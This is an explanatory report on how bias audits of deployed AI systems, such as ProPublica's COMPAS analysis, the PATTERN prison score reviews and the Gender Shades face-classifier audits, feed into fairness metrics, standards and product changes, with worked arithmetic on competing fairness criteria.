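# How bias audits of deployed AI systems feed into revised fairness metrics and standards

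## What bias audits, fairness metrics and standards are

A bias audit is a structured test of whether an AI system's results or errors differ between groups of people, for example between women and men or between Black and white applicants. Bias audits matter most for deployed systems, which are already in use on real people. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists studies of systems that place advertisements, screen tenants, flag families to child welfare services, score defendants and sort job applicants. The auditor usually reports the result as a fairness metric, a number that compares the system's results or errors across groups. Sometimes an audit also changes how later systems are tested, because researchers revise the metric or a standards body adds a new method to a standard. A standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something.

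Definitions of "audit" vary. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on software for analysing DNA evidence, borrows a broad one, "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" against stated expectations, and includes reviews by the organisation that built the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a stricter kind of audit, in which the auditor must have formal access to the system and must reach a determination, such as pass or fail. These requirements would exclude most journalists and academics, who have made some of the best-known findings of bias without any access, so the broad definition fits the history better.

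### Who audits, and what they can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system, including the learned numbers (weights) that determine its behaviour. Outside-the-box access covers material around the system, including training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

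A developer that audits its own product can have all of this, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share internal results. Raji and colleagues add that internal teams tend to look at the problems that are easiest to measure and fix.

A paid assessor sees only what the contract allows. The company that pays may also control what the assessor publishes, which is the main reason to read such reports with care.

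An outside auditor working without the developer's consent has black-box access at best, and sometimes only public records of the system's decisions. The auditor can choose what to investigate and publish the findings, but usually cannot trace a difference in outcomes to its cause, because a biased model looks much the same from outside as a sound model with a badly designed filter on top.

People often label these audits first-party, second-party and third-party, but plain descriptions are safer because the labels' meanings vary. Raji and colleagues use "third party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, and they treat unsolicited work by journalists and academics as a different kind of oversight. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the term for any independent organisation that has no contract with the developer.

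An outsider who sees only a system's outputs may not lose much when measuring a gap between groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They trained a second network, standing in for the auditor, to estimate the gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the classifier's internals cut the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's network was large enough to use them. This is roughly what one would expect, because the gap is a difference between average outputs, and the outsider can already see outputs.

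The result reversed in a companion experiment where the developer cheated, sometimes reporting the classifier's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting the swap, regardless of the number of queries. Seeing the raw score behind each answer helped, and so did seeing the first and last of the classifier's three hidden layers, but the middle layer added almost nothing. These were toy classifiers with five inputs, much simpler than a commercial hiring tool. Still, an outsider who measures a gap from outputs has to trust that the outputs come from the real system.

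### The metrics, on one example

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines a tool that screens CVs from 100 applicants who wear blue shoes and 100 who wear red shoes. Fifty of the blue group and 20 of the red group are qualified for the job. Suppose the tool recommends 45 blue applicants, 40 of them qualified, and 24 red applicants, 16 of them qualified.

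| Quantity | Meaning | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | share of the group that gets the favourable result | 45 of 100 = 45% | 24 of 100 = 24% |
| False positive rate | share of unqualified applicants whom the tool wrongly recommends | 5 of 50 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False negative rate | share of qualified applicants whom the tool misses | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| Precision | share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 40 of 45 = 89% | 16 of 24 = 67% |

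Each of the common fairness criteria demands that one or more of these rows match.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. The tool's rates of 45% and 24% differ by 21 percentage points, so it fails. Auditors often express the same comparison as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here the ratio is 24 ÷ 45, or 0.53. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives the usual test as a ratio of at least 0.8, known as the 80% or four-fifths rule, which the tool also fails.

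Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of a recommendation in every group, or in other words that false negative rates match. The tool passes, since it finds 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups. Equalized odds is stricter and requires matching false positive rates too. The tool passes again. Both criteria come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, where equalized odds has this form:

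P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here Ŷ is the tool's decision, Y is the true label (1 for qualified) and A is the group. Equal opportunity requires this condition only for qualified people (y = 1).

Predictive parity reverses the previous condition. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as requiring that a positive decision be equally likely to be correct in every group, so the precision row must match across groups. Here it doesn't, because one in three recommended red applicants is unqualified, compared with one in nine recommended blue applicants.

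The same 69 recommendations therefore meet two fairness criteria and fail two others. When groups differ in their share of qualified people, no realistic tool can meet all four.

Researchers disagree about which criterion deserves the most weight. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because a tool can satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. They also object that it rules out perfect accuracy. In the shoe example, a flawless tool would recommend 50 blue and 20 red applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.4, which is worse than the flawed tool's 0.53.

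One argument for demographic parity is that the other metrics depend on who counts as "qualified", which someone usually decides from past records that may reflect discrimination. Napolitano's red-shoe applicants are scarce among past hires because employers discriminated against them, and an auditor who uses equalized odds treats those records as correct. This is a problem with the target variable, the quantity that a model learns to predict, which may be a poor stand-in for what its users care about. Demographic parity is also easier to check, because an auditor can compute selection rates from decisions alone. Every other metric in the table requires knowing who was in fact qualified, which outsiders often cannot find out.

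A tool's fairness metrics can change even if the tool stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that demographic parity and predictive parity can drift when the share of qualified people changes in one group, because both depend on that share. If 40 red applicants are qualified next year instead of 20, and the tool keeps the same error rates, it will recommend 32 qualified and 6 unqualified red applicants, 38 in all. The impact ratio will rise to 0.84, and the tool will pass the four-fifths rule.

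Most real tools produce a score, and the user sets a threshold above which the tool reports a positive result. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Error rates therefore depend on the threshold, and an audit at one threshold may reveal little about the same system at another.

Chance can also distort a measured rate. The tool found 16 of 20 qualified red applicants, but with so few people, that 80% is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing a single value with a fixed cut-off raises false alarms in small groups and misses real differences in large ones. Ferrara would have auditors run statistical tests instead, and admit that below a certain group size there is too little data to draw a conclusion. Small samples become a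 bigger problem as auditors divide people more finely, by race, sex and age together, and these smaller groups are often the ones they most want to examine.

### The documents that can follow an audit

An audit finding can end up in several kinds of document, and they differ a good deal in force.

| Document | What it is | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Research metric | a measure that researchers propose in a paper | not at all |
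| Dataset guideline | advice on whom a dataset should include and how to describe it | only where a journal, buyer or regulator insists |
| Technical report | background: surveys, experiments, the state of the art | not at all; it sets no requirements |
| Technical specification | a method that experts are still developing, out for use and comment | voluntary |
| International standard | rules, guidelines or test methods from a body such as ISO | voluntary, unless a law or contract demands it |
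| Harmonised standard | a European standard that the European Commission requested in support of a law | voluntary, with a legal advantage once the Commission cites it |
| Regulation | law | compulsory |

The distinctions among technical reports, technical specifications and international standards follow ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines "technical specification" differently, as any document that prescribes technical requirements. Under the regulation, a standard is a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted and "with which compliance is not compulsory".

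The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and harmonised standards fill in the technical detail. These standards are voluntary, and the European Commission confirms that a company may demonstrate compliance another way. But a company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to make the whole case itself, so many will prefer to follow it.

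The advantage begins only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a harmonised standard has no special legal status, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*. The first standard in support of the AI Act, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The Act is taking effect in stages and will be fully in effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

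### From a finding to a changed outcome

The route from an audit to a better result for the people affected has five links, which together make up the feedback loop.

1. **Finding.** An auditor measures a difference between groups in a deployed system and reports it to someone who can act.
2. **Revised metric or guideline.** Researchers or a testing body change what they measure, or change their advice on what data a developer should collect.
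3. **Standard.** A committee writes the new method into a formal document. In Europe only representatives of the national standardisation bodies may vote to adopt one, and the law requires consensus, so a finding needs support among people who may have had no part in the audit.
4. **Adoption.** Developers and users apply the method to systems in service.
5. **Outcome.** The people whom the system sorts get different decisions, or suffer fewer wrong ones.

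It is a loop because the next auditor can test the changed system. However, a finding need not pass through all five links. A developer can repair a system within weeks of an audit without any standard being involved, and a legislature can write a metric directly into law. The company can also ignore the audit, which Raji and colleagues count among the persistent weaknesses of the arrangement.

Claims that an audit "worked" rest on three kinds of evidence, and people often offer one as if it were another.

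Evidence of compliance, such as a certificate or a legally required audit that a company has published, is the easiest to get, but it may mean little. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* warns of "audit washing", where an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system, and notes that an audit can satisfy a legal requirement while leaving much of the bias unexamined.

Evidence that a score improved is stronger, since it shows that something about the system or its users changed. But Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical figures on every metric of the kind in the table above, even if most people would judge the situations differently, because these metrics use only the decision, the group and the recorded truth.

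A fairness metric can improve without people being treated better. Suppose the employer in the shoe example must raise the impact ratio from 0.53 to 0.8. It could recommend 36 red applicants instead of 24. Only four qualified red applicants remain, so at least eight of the extra twelve would be unqualified, and the false positive rate for the red group would at least double, to 20% or more. The employer could instead recommend 30 blue applicants rather than 45. The ratio would again be 0.8, but no red applicant would gain anything, and at least ten qualified blue applicants would lose a recommendation.

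The two employers would report the same number. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to count who got interviews and jobs before and after the audit, and ideally compare the counts with those of similar employers who changed nothing, to avoid mistaking a general rise in hiring for an effect of the audit. Auditors collect such counts much less often than scores. According to Napolitano, the draft European standard on bias requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends tests of its real-world outcomes.

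## The COMPAS audit, the conflict between fairness metrics, and later risk scores, from 2016

In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an audit of a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was one of the most popular such scores in the United States. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide which defendants to release before trial. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, which its developer, Northpointe, denied. Within a year, researchers proved that the two sides relied on fairness metrics that no realistic score could satisfy together.

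### What ProPublica counted

Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people. It kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to criminal records running to April 2016. It checked 400 random cases and found a matching error rate of 3.75%.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the software labels them low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that both attract more interest from supervision agencies. ProPublica counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic offences and missed court dates. It had two years of records for 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

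| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to get a low rating. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as positive, the ratio of Black to white false positive rates grew to about three to one. In a regression that adjusted for age, gender, prior crimes and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

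ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who had examined a different risk score among 532 men in a work-release programme. Whiteacre found that the score wrongly classified 42.7% of Black men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men, and urged prisons to run the same check. ProPublica had a far larger sample and audience, and it released its data so that critics could redo the calculations.

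### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, now called equivant, did redo them, and in its *Response to ProPublica* it "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It argued that COMPAS met predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for either race. The precision row of the table supports this, and if anything the rating was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

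ProPublica accepted that about 60% of higher-risk ratings were correct for both races, but replied that the mistakes still fell unequally. The two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers, but they measured fairness differently. Northpointe looked at how often people with a given rating reoffend, which a judge reading the rating wants to know, while ProPublica looked at the chance that someone who is not going to reoffend gets a bad rating anyway, which matters to a defendant in that position.

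### Why both sides could be right

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict with a short identity, using ProPublica's Broward data. Within any one group, the identity relates the false positive rate (FPR) to the false negative rate (FNR), the positive predictive value (PPV, or precision) and the base rate p, the share of the group who reoffend.

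In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool catches a fraction 1 − FNR of them. That makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, and the tool flags a fraction FPR of them, which makes (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions equal, N cancels:

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

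Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly (PPV = 1). This follows arithmetically from how the rates are defined, so it applies to a judge's hunches as well as to software.

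In the Broward data, 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants had a new arrest within two years:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 45% |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 23% |

If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.06 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 38%. By this estimate, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 points of the 21-point gap. The rest arises because COMPAS caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, though its slightly higher precision for Black defendants partly offset this.

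Suppose instead that Northpointe had fixed the disparity ProPublica objected to by giving Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants, 23% and 48%. A higher-risk rating would then be correct for 70% of the Black defendants who received it and 59% of the white ones. The new score would be unfair to white defendants by Northpointe's criterion.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in ProPublica's two-year dataset. ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This raised the overall base rate of reoffending to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%, and distorted the precision figures. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive and false negative rates hardly change when the mistake is corrected. Each is calculated only among people with the same true outcome.

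Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Theirs covers scores that are probabilities, with no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: among people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in every group.
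- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in every group.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. This follows because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p. The two balance conditions require non-reoffenders to have the same average score, x, in every group, and reoffenders to have the same average score, y. Each group's base rate therefore satisfies p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to p(1 + x − y) = x. Two different values of p can both satisfy this only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The three researchers also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

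Hardt and colleagues published the equalized odds metric in October 2016. It in effect restates ProPublica's complaint as a requirement that false positive and false negative rates each be equal across groups. They also proposed a way to meet the requirement without changing the score. The user sets a separate threshold for each group, adding some randomness where no pair of thresholds equalizes both rates. Their worked example used credit scores, so the metric is hard to attribute to the COMPAS audit. The method has an obvious drawback, because two people with the same score can be treated differently on account of race.

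The impossibility results take the base rate as given, and in the COMPAS data that rate is based on arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones, and some predictions counted as correct reflect policing rather than differences in conduct. ProPublica quotes a 2013 study that raised this possibility about another risk score. The theorems also show only that several kinds of parity cannot all be achieved at once. They do not show that any particular gap is as small as it could be, and a tool can fail both sides' criteria at the same time.

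### Whether COMPAS changed

Northpointe did not accept that COMPAS needed fixing. After *Science Advances* published a critical article, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, in January 2018, the company, by then called equivant, again defended its product. It argued in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the article wrongly described COMPAS as a risk model with 137 inputs, when most of those items measure a person's needs and play no part in the prediction. That may be true, but the formula is proprietary, so outsiders had to infer how it worked and would struggle to tell whether the company later adjusted it. It is unclear whether Northpointe ever revised COMPAS because of the audit.

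There is good evidence that the audit changed research. Chouldechova worked directly from ProPublica's data, and government reviewers now cite the paper when they explain why a risk score cannot meet every definition of fairness. The evidence is weaker for the common view that the audit changed COMPAS less than it changed research. That view rests mostly on the company's refusal to concede, which does not show that the product stayed the same. Improvements can also appear in a product's successors, and the best-documented successor is a risk score that the US government built for its own prisons.

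### PATTERN, the federal prison score

The First Step Act, a US law of December 2018, required the Justice Department to develop a risk tool for federal prisoners and to review it every year, including for racial and ethnic neutrality. The department also had to ensure that any disparities "are reduced to the greatest extent possible". ProPublica's audit may have contributed to that requirement, but Eric Holder, as attorney general, had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study bias in risk scores before the audit.

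The tool, PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), has four points scales, which predict general and violent reoffending for men and for women. On the men's general scale, being under 26 adds 35 points, the longest criminal history adds 40, and completing 11 or more programmes subtracts 12. The total places each prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of time credits for every 30 days of approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales earn 15 days, so a wrong score can deprive someone of months of credits.

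The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the fourth review, includes the full scoring guide and the counts of right and wrong predictions by race. Anyone can therefore check the arithmetic, which was not possible with COMPAS. The institute, the Justice Department's research agency, hired outside academics to do the analysis.

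The reviewers report several bias measures but give priority to differential prediction, which occurs when people of different races with the same score reoffend at different rates. To test for it, they fit a regression that predicts reoffending from the score alone, then add race. If race improves the prediction, the score means different things for different groups. This approach is much closer to Northpointe's idea of fairness than to ProPublica's. The reviewers distinguish differential prediction from "differential impact", their term for differences in how groups are distributed across the risk categories, which they do not count as bias in itself.

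The fourth review covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. On the men's general scale, with medium and high risk counted as a positive result and three years of follow-up, it found:

| Men | Reoffended | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV | Reoffending compared with white men at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 19% | 37% | 72% | – |
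| Black | 50% | 41% | 23% | 66% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42% | 23% | 39% | 66% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72% | 41% | 25% | 83% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 28% | 12% | 37% | 67% | 9.3 points lower |

PATTERN's false positive rates for Black and white men are similar to those of COMPAS, but the same explanation does not apply. If PATTERN had had the same PPV and FNR for Black men as for white men, the false positive rate for Black men would have been 25% by Chouldechova's identity, but it was 41%. A higher-risk rating was also less likely to be correct for Black men, so on this scale PATTERN fails both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's, although no theorem required it to fail both.

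This is clearer in the figures for women. Black women reoffended less often than white women (27% against 34%), which by the same calculation should have lowered their false positive rate to about 8%. The actual rate was 13%, compared with 11% for white women.

For the men's violence scale, an auditor's conclusion would have depended on which metric they reported. The false positive rate was 47% for Black men and 29% for white men, which ProPublica would call bias against Black men. But Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent offence than white men with the same score, so by the reviewers' preferred measure the scale was too lenient towards Black men.

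### What the reviews changed

The first review, in January 2021, found errors in how the tool's items had been scored and coded, and the consultants rebuilt the tool as version 1.3. The new version corrected the errors but, as the National Institute of Justice acknowledges, "neither exacerbated nor solved" the racial bias.

In April 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* announced new cut points between the risk categories on the general scales, partly to reduce racial disparities. According to GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, the department estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might now qualify as minimum or low risk. The department left the violence scales unchanged to protect public safety.

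Moving a cut point changes who falls into each category, but not the underlying scores or their differential prediction. The fourth review found that the overprediction of general reoffending had worsened for Black men since the previous cohort, and that the gap for Black women had grown from 6.9 to 7.9 points. The new cut points still probably helped prisoners more than any other revision, because they let more people earn credits at the higher rate.

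WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022) reports that the department said it could reduce some of the score's disparities, "but not without tradeoffs", such as less accurate predictions. The department also feared legal trouble if the algorithm took race into account, as the repair that Hardt and colleagues proposed would. Another option would be to predict convictions instead of arrests. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the necessary data, but a year later the reviewers could not say when the data would be ready.

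As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no PATTERN review newer than August 2024, although the First Step Act calls for one every year. In more recent figures from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026), PATTERN rated 59% of Black prisoners and 35% of white prisoners as medium or high risk at the end of 2024. These figures cover only the ratings, so they cannot be used to work out how many were wrong.

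The larger gap in the evidence is that all four reviews studied people who left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020. Analysts calculated these people's scores afterwards from old records. The reviews therefore test how accurate the tool's predictions would have been, but cannot show whether using it led to anyone being released earlier or held longer. The next cohort was to be the first to include prisoners whom the bureau had actually scored.

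Even people with good scores may not have all their earned credits applied. BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026), an article on a site that campaigns for changes in federal prisons, quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office looked at 29,934 people who had earned enough credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement between March and December 2024. For 21,190 of them, or 71%, the Bureau of Prisons had not applied all their credits.

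## The Gender Shades audit and how the named companies responded, from 2018

*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested software that labels a photographed face as male or female. This task differs from face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold the software as an API, a service that other developers call from their own applications. The three companies learned of the audit in December 2017, and all released new versions of their face analysis products within about six months. Northpointe, by contrast, disputed ProPublica's audit and may never have changed its product.

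### The test set and the first results

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined the photo collections that researchers already used as tests. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

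Gender Shades introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a test set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations have skin colours near opposite ends of the human range. The portraits were an easy test because most of the politicians faced the camera in decent light.

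A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest) and which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades. They acknowledged that three of the scale's six types can describe people usually seen as white, which leaves few for everyone else. They grouped types I–III as lighter and IV–VI as darker, partly because anyone judging skin from a photo can easily be off by one type. They labelled gender based on names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the products offered only two.

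The products gave the wrong gender for these shares of each group in April and May 2017:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The test set had about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could move their error rates by five or six points in either direction, far too little to explain the gaps. Comparing results by sex or skin type alone would have hidden much of the problem. Face++, for example, did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

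Gender Shades defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, or precision, but its figures add up only if the rate is the share of each group's faces that the product got wrong. For Face++, errors on 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men come to about 10% overall, which matches the reported figure, whereas the stated definition would give about 12%. The published rates are therefore closer to a false negative rate than to the precision figures that Northpointe relied on.

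The quality of the African portraits can't be the main cause of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African politicians, who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people and whose portraits were consistent in lighting and pose. Microsoft's product made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the only cause, because the products may have learned from too few examples of certain face shapes or hairstyles. Outsiders couldn't check this because the companies' documentation did not describe the training data.

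### Notice, publication and the second test

The auditors disclosed their findings much as security researchers disclose software flaws. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, without company names, to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. They named the companies publicly in February 2018, first in a *New York Times* article and then in a conference presentation, where Buolamwini also showed IBM's updated results. Naming several competitors at once put pressure on each not to be the one that did nothing. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

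In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and a small face recognition firm called Kairos.

| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
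| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

The named companies narrowed the gaps in their error rates without getting worse at classifying men, although a company could satisfy a fairness metric that way. Accuracy for lighter men did not fall, and overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. IBM's error rate for darker women fell by only about half, compared with roughly nine tenths for Microsoft and Face++, and its product still misclassified one darker woman in six.

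Amazon and Kairos, newly audited in August 2018, come close to being a comparison group, which bias audits rarely have. They sold similar products in the same market as the named companies. Their error rates for darker women were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. If every company had been fixing this problem at the same pace regardless of the audit, Amazon and Kairos should have scored about as well as Microsoft and Face++ did in August 2018.

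The comparison has several weaknesses, however. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how much, if at all, either had improved by 2018. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, which means that the audit had affected Kairos too. Five companies are also too few to separate the effect of being named from differences in money, staff or data.

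Using the same photographs twice is also a problem. The auditors had not given the test set to any company, but the published paper described it well enough for a company to copy. IBM built a replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on it, about a fifth of the rate in the second test. The main reason for the difference seems to be that IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer.

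### Whether the improvement extended to other faces and tasks

A third test in October 2019 used new photographs. For *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) collected pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, and tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered. In gender classification, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai.

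Amazon had a gap of 31 points before it was named in Raji and Buolamwini's results in January 2019. It then released a new version, and nine months after the results appeared, it had almost no gap. The celebrity portraits may have been easier than the parliamentary ones, and companies may have trained on them because they came from a public dataset, but Clarifai still did badly on them. Together with the 2018 results, Amazon's improvement is fairly strong evidence that being named led companies to fix the problem.

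The companies seem to have fixed only the problem the auditors had publicised. The same Microsoft and Amazon products also estimated age, which no audit had covered, and there the gap between the best and worst groups was about 29 points for both. Some of that gap may reflect the celebrities' ages, since the lighter-skinned women in the set were on average five years younger than the darker-skinned women.

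A later audit on Indian faces found further errors, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Face++ misclassified 14.68% of women, compared with about 4% of darker-skinned women in the 2018 test. Microsoft's software failed to detect a face in 3.17% of the pictures, or more than a thousand people.

None of these tests measured effects on people. The auditors tested a component, and nobody has published a list of the applications that used it or of the decisions that changed when it improved. The harms that Buolamwini described to Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) came from a different task, face verification. Uber used it to check drivers' identities, and it repeatedly locked out transgender drivers. One received more than 100 verification requests in 18 months and was then suspended. A better gender classifier would not have helped that driver. Better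 gender classification also did not settle the wider question of bias in face recognition. In 2019, tests by the US standards agency NIST found large differences in false positives between racial groups.

### New face datasets and the objections to them

Microsoft, IBM and Kairos all suggested more varied training data as the remedy. In January 2019, IBM published Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under Creative Commons licences. The licences allowed reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had agreed to take part in face recognition research.

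Raji and colleagues argue in *Saving Face* that this kind of repair can burden the people it is meant to help. Building a balanced dataset from a mostly white source means taking a larger share of the available pictures of Black people, a flaw in their own celebrity dataset. They also cite a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces without seeking the citizens' consent. Better accuracy may also make surveillance of a group more effective, so more data is not obviously in that group's interest.

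The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the parliamentary portraits in the original test set because the EU's data protection law now covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It planned to release the original outputs of the companies' systems instead. Researchers could reanalyse those outputs but couldn't use them to test a new product.

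Meta instead built Casual Conversations, two collections of videos of people who had agreed to take part. The first has 3,011 people, all recorded in North America, and the second has 5,567, none recorded in Europe or Africa. Meta also released FACET, a set of 31,702 images for fairness tests, without the subjects' consent.

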